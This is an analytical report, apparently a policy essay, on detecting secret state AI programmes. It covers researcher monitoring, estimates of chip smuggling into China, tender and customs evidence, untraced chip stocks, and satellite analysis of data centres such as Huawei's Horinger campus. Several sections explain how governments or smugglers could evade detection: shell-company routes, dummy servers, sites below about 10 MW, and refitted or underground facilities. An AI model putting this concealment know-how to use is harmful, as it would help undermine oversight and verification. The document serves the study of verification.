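The restrictions are therefore weak evidence of a secret programme, and they also weaken other evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of top AI researchers would normally stop travelling abroad in a given year, compared with 90% of those who join a secret programme. A researcher who joins is then 18 times as likely to stop travelling as one who doesn't. If general restrictions keep half of all top researchers at home, the ratio falls below two. The rules would give any secret recruits good cover, whatever the government intended.

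### How few people could build a frontier model

The Manhattan Project needed its huge workforce mostly to build and run its plants. An AI programme can buy its chips and hire ordinary contractors to build its data centres. The contractors don't need to know what the chips will do, so the number of people who understand the programme's purpose could be much smaller.

In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (August 2025), Heath asked David Luan, who then led Amazon's AGI research laboratory, how many people in the world could plan and carry out the training of a frontier model. Luan said he would trust "probably sub-150" people "with a giant dollar amount of compute", an estimate that has been widely repeated.

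Luan also explained why adding people does not help much. Programmers can divide a word processor into parts, with one person writing the save function and another designing the screen. But a frontier model is a single product, and a decision about one stage of its training can affect all the others unpredictably. He would therefore rather have ten of the best people than a hundred average ones.

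But 150 is Luan's estimate of the number of possible leaders, not of the staff a programme needs. He thought about 500 more people would be extremely valuable contributors, for a total of fewer than 1,000. That total excludes the technicians who keep a large cluster running, the people who prepare its data, and everyone who makes chips or guards buildings. Luan was also answering off the cuff, based on his own sense of whom he would trust. He did not say how many of the 150 were in China, where he presumably knew fewer people.

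The pool of experts can also grow quickly. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or finance could make a big difference very fast. With a few experienced leaders, a patient government could train its own specialists, whom foreign agencies might never have heard of.

Scher's estimate is much larger because he counts the people inspectors would need to watch rather than those who could lead a project. His figures range from thousands, for the technical staff of the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. He considers tens of thousands reasonable.

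A small pool of people makes a secret easier to keep because fewer can reveal it, but it also makes each disappearance more noticeable. If ten of Luan's 150 people stopped answering messages, their friends and former colleagues would soon talk about it. A government could avoid this by enlisting an existing company team and leaving everyone at their desks.

### Watching people instead of machines

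Insiders exposed the Shenzhen project, so watching people seems a promising way to find a secret AI programme. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying a future ban on some AI research. For finding secret projects, he puts whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers and officials.

Scher wants whistleblowers to have secure, anonymous channels and strong incentives. His model is the US financial regulator's reward scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state programme would pay no such penalties, so other governments would have to fund the rewards. Large rewards could also attract liars like Curveball, the refugee who made up a story about mobile germ factories in Iraq, so investigators would need to check each report against other evidence.

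Baker and colleagues would let staff report only specific kinds of violation, and not in public. Companies could then accept the scheme without fearing that it would expose all their trade secrets. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing relatively ready to use because it needs no new technology, whereas many of the devices they propose for monitoring chips do not exist yet.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, goes further in its draft treaty. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, an international agency could do three things:

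- interview researchers who used to work on banned topics or now work in neighbouring fields;
- monitor where these researchers are and who employs them;
- place permanent auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research.

Monitoring researchers' jobs and whereabouts would address a gap, because ASML cannot control where its former employees work and European privacy laws limit how far it can track them. A retired engineer is generally free to take another job, although a China watcher quoted by Semafor called the Shenzhen project a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Passing on ASML's secrets would be a breach, but that is hard to prove when nobody outside the project knows where he works. Even a successful lawsuit may achieve little. ASML won $845 million in 2019 from a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared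 bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with state support.

Monitoring would also intrude on tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. It could easily turn into suspicion of Chinese-born engineers in general, since the Shenzhen recruiters were looking for them. Two Chinese nationals at ASML told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had approached them, and both still worked there. MIRI's draft would keep as much personal information confidential as possible. Even so, a register of the world's leading AI researchers and their whereabouts would help anyone recruiting for a secret programme, as well as governments that want to silence particular scientists. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of his mechanisms for political repression.

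The monitoring would be least effective against the governments that most needed watching, because a state that can issue identity cards in false names can also invent an employer or an address. Foreign agencies could look for contradictions in the state's records, but Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find it hard to verify what intelligence agencies report.

Interviews have a similar weakness. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of their own officials. Interviews might still catch people who had not rehearsed, like the Soviet technicians who admitted to smallpox work before their superiors contradicted them. Lie detectors are unlikely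 to solve the problem. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that such tests are reliable for screening.

Pressure on families may be the hardest obstacle to whistleblowing. Scher proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their relatives, because someone who fears for a spouse or child at home is unlikely to speak. The offer would help much less if the family needs official permission to leave, as some Chinese executives' families now do. Reuters's sources talked without any known reward or asylum, but they could stay anonymous, which a witness before an international inspectorate might not be able to do.

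All of these methods would become less useful if AI systems took over much of the research from people, as Scher expects. He points out that inspectors could monitor AI systems intensively with fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would raise, but they would first have to find the chips running those systems.

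## Restricted chips in China: what procurement records show and miss

Outsiders can count chips better than any other part of a secret AI programme, because so few companies make them. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this fast memory, and packaging joins it to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC for packaging at a comparable scale. The chip companies publish their revenue, so analysts can divide it by the price of a chip to estimate how many they have sold.

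Chips are harder to trace after the first sale. Nvidia often sells to server makers, which sell to cloud companies and distributors, which may resell them. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that chips probably leaked to China from his "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

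Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China, which it normally refuses. The smuggling that followed breaks American law, but selling the chips is legal in China, so the trade has left evidence in indictments and customs records abroad and in contracts and online advertisements inside China. This evidence gives some idea of how many chips can go untracked.

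### How the chips get there

Smugglers often order servers through a company outside China that looks like an ordinary customer and passes them on. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. They allege that $2.5 billion worth went to one such company, which could not have stored or used that many. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China.

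Smugglers can send restricted chips through a third country so that the paperwork shows a legal destination, but that country's customs records may then disagree with China's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such figures rarely match exactly, partly because countries treat goods in transit differently, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

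Some sellers told reporters that they had labelled shipments as tea or toys. Inside China, a buyer can hide a few restricted chips in a large contract for many other products.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case, alleging that he used his companies as fronts for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. One of his companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators used dummy servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China. No court has ruled on these charges. One of the three defendants in the new indictment is awaiting trial and the other two are at large.

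Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, the servers for 100,000 H100s would cost $6 billion to $8 billion instead of about $4 billion, which a government that wanted secrecy could probably afford.

### From twelve cases to 660,000 H100e

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the AI compute in China.

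The calculation starts with twelve alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The smallest is a college student with six chips. Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up almost nine-tenths of the total. The Megaspeed figure comes from a subtraction: the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

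- **Arrival:** some of the chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and anything from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips.
- **Accuracy:** some reports may be false or exaggerated, so it keeps about 80% of the total.
- **Detection:** most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. It assumes that the known cases represent about 25% of the total, but possibly as little as 10%. It gives the upper limit as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

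Taking the middle of each range gives a rough estimate. Three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others add up to 191,000 H100e. Keeping 80% of that leaves 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. The full simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, has a median of 530,000.

Changing only the detection rate moves the estimate from 190,000 at 80% to 1.5 million at 10%. That covers nearly all of Epoch AI's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and nobody knows how closely chip smuggling resembles either.

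A second calculation starts from the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The result is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two calculations to get its final estimate. The resulting range is narrower than either calculation's own range, which is justified only if the errors in the two methods are independent. They may not be, since some of the same chips probably appear in both.

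Epoch AI counted Super Micro and Megaspeed separately because they appeared to involve different suppliers, but prosecutors alleged in the December indictment that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed. If all of the missing Megaspeed chips came from the Super Micro scheme, the rough total would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000. The indictment also makes it more likely than it seemed in April that Megaspeed's chips reached China, because a criminal charge is stronger evidence than a gap in an inventory.

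### The earlier estimate for 2024

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, but that the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report's model included small orders through shell companies and bulk orders by real cloud companies that re-exported part of what they bought. The later allegations about Megaspeed fit the cloud-company route.

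CNAS also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can easily advertise chips they don't have.

The table shows medians with 90% ranges. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, built on the CNAS figures to make the earlier estimate for 2025.

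| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's newer estimate for 2024 is about 25% higher than CNAS's in chips and 50% higher in computing power, because it assumes that smugglers moved fewer of the older A100s. The two estimates are not independent, since Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number of sellers in 2024, and most of its assumptions about their sales, from CNAS.

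The Malaysian customs gap is more useful as a check because it doesn't depend on reporters finding smugglers. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. If smuggling explains the gap, that many went through a single route, and a total in the hundreds of thousands looks plausible.

### What Chinese tenders reveal

Chinese universities and government bodies publish many of their purchases, and some of the documents name the chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. It also used South-East Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million,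 enough for a few hundred H100s.

The individual purchases are small. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that a state telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract.

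Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in about 150,000 chips over a period of the same length as the one the contracts covered. The contracts therefore revealed fewer than one chip in 2,000. C4ADS acknowledges that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Private companies, which probably buy most of the chips, do not have to publish tenders.

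Other investigators have searched more documents. C4ADS (2024) reviewed over 100,000 and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. He found American chips disguised in some records as part of "domestic" Chinese servers.

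About 500 of those records showed military units seeking Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware, citing a New York Times report. The units included some that simulate nuclear explosions and some that carry out cyberattacks. But the records start in 2019, three years before the export controls, so not all 500 show attempts to evade the controls.

A tender is also weaker evidence than a delivered chip. In *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*, Reuters found that universities and research institutes had bought the banned chips through resellers, but could not tell whether the resellers were using stock from before the ban. The Wire China identified 23 Nvidia partner companies that had won contracts with buyers under American sanctions for military ties, but the records did not show that every contract included Nvidia products.

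The tenders are good evidence that the Chinese military wants American AI chips. They can't show whether it also has a secret AGI programme, because a government that wanted to hide one would not advertise its purchases.

### The 4.5 million chips without a named owner

Counting the world's chips is another way to look for a hidden cluster. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million of those to remain unaccounted for, and they use that number as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

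They call these units chips, but the figures appear to be H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. The other published figures also fit:

| Owner at the end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (71%) | 14.3 |
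| CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers, without smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
| **Total** | **20.2** |

The first three rows add up to the 15.7 million with a named owner, but nobody has traced these chips to a building. Epoch AI mostly estimates each large company's share of Nvidia's revenue from analysts' reports and Nvidia's own statements, then compares the result with the company's spending. The margins of error are large. The estimate for Google's own chips alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, and that 1.4 million gap is bigger than the proposed limit on a hidden cluster.

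Most of the 3.36 million in the last category probably have ordinary owners. These owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects in countries such as France and Canada, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e. The category also includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them to someone before they disappeared. Subtracting the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 still leaves 2.7 million.

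The count rules out a secret cluster as large as 5 million H100e. That would have needed a quarter of the world's stock, which is more than all the chips without a named owner (the "everyone else" category). The count does not rule out a cluster of 100,000 H100e, which would have needed only 3% of the chips in that category.

The total AI compute in China is a more useful limit. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips to the 1.12 million gives about 1.8 million H100e, or 2.7 million at the top of the smuggling range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* stresses that chips in its "China" category are not necessarily government-owned, but the government could order companies to pool them. If the government took 500,000 H100e, over a quarter of the 1.8 million, other Chinese companies would notice the shortage. Outsiders might still blame the export controls, which already cause shortages.

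The count sets no useful limit for the United States, because a secret programme could rent 100,000 H100e from the five companies in the first row and use less than 1% of what they own.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips, almost half the untraced remainder at the end of 2025.

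CNAS suggests checking more directly, with software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. This would replace some of the estimates with actual locations. It could not locate chips whose owners refused to take part, but investigators could start with those owners.

### Would missing chips point to a secret programme?

Most of the smuggled chips probably went to ordinary businesses. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. In 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and one seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Chinese AI developers had good reason to buy restricted chips. CNAS knew the hardware used for 22 notable models developed only in China, and just two of them had used Chinese chips.

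A secret programme would barely affect the smuggling estimates. If it had taken an extra 100,000 H100-equivalents, the true total might have been 760,000 instead of 660,000, and both figures are well inside the estimated range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Evidence of official involvement would not prove that the chips were for a secret AGI programme either. Oreskovic cites a New York Times report that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. The agency might have wanted chips for the armed forces or for Chinese companies, or information about the American export controls.

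A Chinese programme might not need smuggled chips. Before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had legally sold China enough of these weaker chips to equal the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, not counting smuggled chips. Huawei's chips don't appear in any foreign company's sales figures, and outsiders don't know how many each Chinese customer has.

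Huawei's total output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and could fall to around 1% by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory. If China succeeds in making its own advanced lithography machines and memory, foreign analysts will have much less to count.

Certain purchasing patterns would be better evidence of a state project than missing chips alone:

- **Chips that never come up for sale.** If many more chips left the legal supply chain than reached Chinese sellers, one large user might be absorbing them. At present the estimate from the Chinese market is the higher of the two, 700,000 H100e against 530,000, but the ranges are too wide to reveal a missing 100,000.
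- **Matching orders from unrelated companies.** Several new companies might order the same model of chip within a few months, along with the fast network switches that connect thousands of chips. Chips for resale more often go to many buyers in lots of a few hundred.
- **A large buyer without a business.** It would own tens of thousands of chips but have no product, cloud customers or visible investors.
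- **Missing Huawei chips.** Analysts might estimate that Huawei had made many more chips than known Chinese companies and data centres were using.

The most suspicious sign would be a large buyer without a business, because a company that spends billions on chips normally has to earn the money back. A start-up may have no customers before its first product, but it would still need investors to pay for 100,000 chips. A government could avoid all of these signs by having an established cloud company place the order.

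## Finding data centres from space

Sales figures can show how many chips exist but not which buildings they are in. But a building full of AI chips gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment usually has to stand outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. Anyone can buy the pictures, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

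Epoch AI uses satellite pictures to estimate the computing power of large data centres around the world. Its published method is a good guide to how much outsiders can learn from pictures of a roof and how much they need to know beforehand.

### From a news story to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts with tips from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. The New York Times, for instance, reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite pictures of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because Amazon had put up similar ones in Indiana. They have also come across sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they found Amazon and Microsoft ones.

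From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. FAS adds that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. But designs vary. Chinese substations are often indoors, and Meta has put part of its Prometheus data centre in Ohio in weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

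Permits give details that satellite images can't. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their combined power is a rough guide to how much electricity the site uses.

Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from the cooling units. Its researchers need images at about 30 centimetres per pixel to count individual fans. They used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, size and fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow given in a permit corresponds to about 212 MW.

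Two formulas then turn cooling into chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, bringing the total to about 1,450 watts per H100. A site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 69,000 H100s.

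Satellite pictures do not show which chips are inside a data centre. Epoch AI usually assumes that the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier. Sometimes the owner discloses more. Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, partly because its gas turbines looked connected and partly because of Musk's posts.

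### How far off the estimates can be

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double Epoch AI's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had used the same figures to adjust it. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

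Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's researchers first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A smaller error of this kind might have produced a plausible estimate.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite pictures reveal little about the number and type of chips at a site or how much power it uses. FAS replies that the pictures can still confirm construction and give a broad idea of capacity. For anyone looking for a secret programme, missing a site altogether is a bigger problem than misjudging its capacity. A broad idea is enough, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would still distinguish a site for 100,000 chips from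 an office block.

Epoch AI's catalogue covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, as 404 Media reported. Epoch AI has since widened its search, and by 3 December 2026 it put the catalogue's coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The catalogue still misses many sites below 100 MW and, with a few exceptions, leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It could easily miss a secret programme in an older, refitted data centre.

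Amazon's standard data centre is also a problem for the method. It can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, and fans are the most useful clue. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as the AI equipment in each building draws more power.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied Epoch AI's method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one roof had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling at all. Powerful AI chips would need far more cooling, so Cottier and Bye excluded that zone. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW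 of IT power.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that these four buildings were running. One picture showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured ghost images, because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, also mentions cars parked in front of one building. By August 2026 three of the four buildings appeared to be running.

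Cooling equipment shows how much power a building could use, which may be more than it does use. Epoch AI lowered its figures, to 170 MW for the three running buildings, because only about 76% of the server racks in the area were occupied, according to one report. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

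The result depends heavily on the type of chip. If the same 170 MW powered smuggled H100s instead of Huawei's less efficient chips, the site could hold about 117,000 of them, and its roofs would look the same in satellite images.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China therefore probably has no openly built site on the scale of Colossus 2 in those regions, but a government that wanted to hide one could build it somewhere else.

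Horinger was never a secret. Builders began to clear the land in October 2023 after an official ceremony, Huawei published documents about the servers, and the local government announced progress on one of the buildings. Without this public information, an analyst could still have watched large buildings with dense cooling replace the villages there. The first building took 20 months from cleared land to operation, which is a long time to hide construction from satellites. But the analyst would have had much more trouble working out who owned the site and which chips it used.

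Even China's ordinary data centres are hard for foreigners to survey. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of their total capacity differ by a factor of 15. Several of the largest landlords are not listed on any stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Their commercial survey maps more than 1,000 sites totalling over 24 gigawatts. A secret 150 MW site would add about 0.6% to that capacity, far too little to notice from the total alone.

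### Why smaller sites disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect an AI data centre above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide it, but may miss smaller ones.

The direct evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes from Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which missed the four sites below 10 MW in its sample (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW) and found all the larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites there were. The sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable, because a classifier that could spot half of them would still miss all four one time in 16.

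The success rate above 10 MW also does not measure how often the classifier would raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms.

Data centres with fewer chips need less cooling equipment, which is a better reason to expect them to be harder to detect. For sites that nobody is hiding, the table shows the cooling equipment at each size and the number of ordinary sites that look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the cooling only for the three smaller sizes, so the entry for 100,000 H100e is based on Horinger.

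| Site | Power | Cooling outside | Ordinary sites that look alike | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Many towers or chillers, often across several buildings | Other large data centres; the biggest cryptocurrency mines | Likely |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres; some mines and factories | Mostly possible |
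| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres; hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, if any | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres; millions of business premises | Infeasible from outside |

Cooling towers, the most distinctive equipment, make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, which is about the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. This makes the 10 MW threshold more believable than his sample alone would. Smaller sites use equipment that is common on other buildings. Central chillers serve only 3% of American commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so a chiller on a large building does not stand out. Packaged air-conditioning units like those on the smallest sites are on 43% of commercial buildings.

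A site at the 10 MW threshold would already be useful. At the speed assumed earlier for the 100,000-chip cluster, its 10,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, nearly three times the estimate for GPT-4. A site with 1,000 H100s could perform about a quarter of the GPT-4 total in the same time. Both amounts are well below those used in the largest recent training runs, so a programme that wanted to match those runs would need either a site that satellites can detect or many smaller sites sharing the work. But each year, as algorithms improve, more of the work will fit in sites below 10 MW.

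### When the owner is hiding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten separately consider sites whose owners actively hide them. They think 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e with full confidence. The only upper limit they give is their rough estimate that a million chips will remain untraced.

They acknowledge that researchers have not investigated active concealment enough, and that their 10,000 H100e threshold relies on a single open study. With more effort, analysts might detect smaller sites. Nobody has a collection of confirmed secret AI data centres on which to test a classifier, so its success rate on disguised sites is unknown.

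A hidden site would also undermine the first step of Epoch AI's method, since a government need not announce it or publish any permits. Analysts would have to search without a tip. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so photographing it all once would cost about $144 million at the lowest commercial price, and the pictures would soon be out of date. Analysts could reduce the cost by first checking free, low-resolution pictures for cleared land and new buildings, but this would not reveal chips in an existing factory.

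According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a running data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building may be easier to detect than one on the sea floor. The building's heat has to escape through the roof or walls, and an analyst who already suspects the building can look for it there.

### What governments may be able to see

Governments have their own satellites but keep their best capabilities secret. Outsiders can therefore only infer what these satellites can see beyond the public record, mainly from commercial equipment and published proposals.

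Heat can probably show whether a suspected data centre is running. Scher and Thiergart expect infrared satellites to help because a data centre's chips run constantly, which may keep its temperature within a narrow range all day. In December 2025 the thermal-imaging company SatVu (2025) released a picture of a bitcoin miner's data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that showed heat from its cooling systems and substations. SatVu sells such pictures, so it presumably chose a flattering example. Constant heat doesn't reveal whether a data centre is running AI chips or mining bitcoin, because both kinds of machine turn electricity into heat around the clock.

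Commercial thermal satellites are still scarce. SatVu's first one could distinguish details 3.5 metres across by day and night, but it failed in December 2023, according to the European Space Agency. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that SatVu now plans ten satellites that could photograph the same place up to 20 times a day. If a small company can plan this, the American and Chinese governments could probably build something at least as good, and may already have done so.

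Taking pictures more often could reveal more than taking sharper ones. Epoch AI lists only seven high-resolution images of Horinger. An agency that photographed a site every day might see transformers and chillers being delivered, or see the interior before builders closed the roof. Radar satellites would help because they can take pictures at night and through cloud, so a builder could not avoid being photographed by waiting for bad weather.

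Other methods of searching from a distance would add less. Drones and aircraft can take much more detailed pictures, but a foreign state can keep them out of its airspace. Intercepted communications might reveal little about a training run, because most of the traffic between chips stays on the site's internal network. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared pictures to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Without a treaty, a government would need a spy or a defector instead of inspectors.

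In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute abroad without the other side's cooperation. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images with human sources, intercepted signals and chip supply chain records to try to learn where foreign competitors have large numbers of chips and how they use them. IFP compares this with the way the agencies track uranium and plutonium to support international nuclear inspectors.

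IFP argues that countries can't rely on an agreement to manage AI risks if one of them may have large unreported data centres. The technology for checking how declared data centres use their chips is also immature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on it. If governments wanted an agreement soon, they would have to depend heavily on their intelligence agencies.

A second recommendation is to bring staff from the NSA, the CIA and the FBI together in one organisation to study Chinese technology. They would gather information on AI executives, researchers, regulators and chip companies, and analysts across the agencies could read the raw reports. This could fill the main gap in the Horinger study, where the pictures showed how much cooling the buildings had but Cottier and Bye had to infer the chips from Huawei's sales.

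IFP evidently thinks current efforts are inadequate, although a think tank can't know everything the agencies already do. China has the same reason to watch American data centres. Its analysts probably have an easier task with commercial sites, because many American local governments publish permits online, but those permits wouldn't help them find a site that the US government had kept out of public records.

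## Underground and undersea sites: Beijing Military City and the sea floor

Epoch AI's satellite method depends on spotting outdoor cooling equipment. A government that knew this might put its chips in tunnels or on the sea bed, where satellites cannot photograph them. One American analyst has suggested that China could be planning a secret AGI data centre inside a partly underground military complex outside Beijing.

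### The case for a data centre at Beijing Military City

On 30 January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's army was building an enormous complex about 30 km south-west of Beijing. American intelligence expects it to become a wartime command centre with bunkers for the country's leaders, and some analysts have nicknamed it Beijing Military City. El Cronista's *China está construyendo un complejo militar*, a Spanish version of the report, says the site covers about 600 hectares (1,500 acres) and that construction began in mid-2024.

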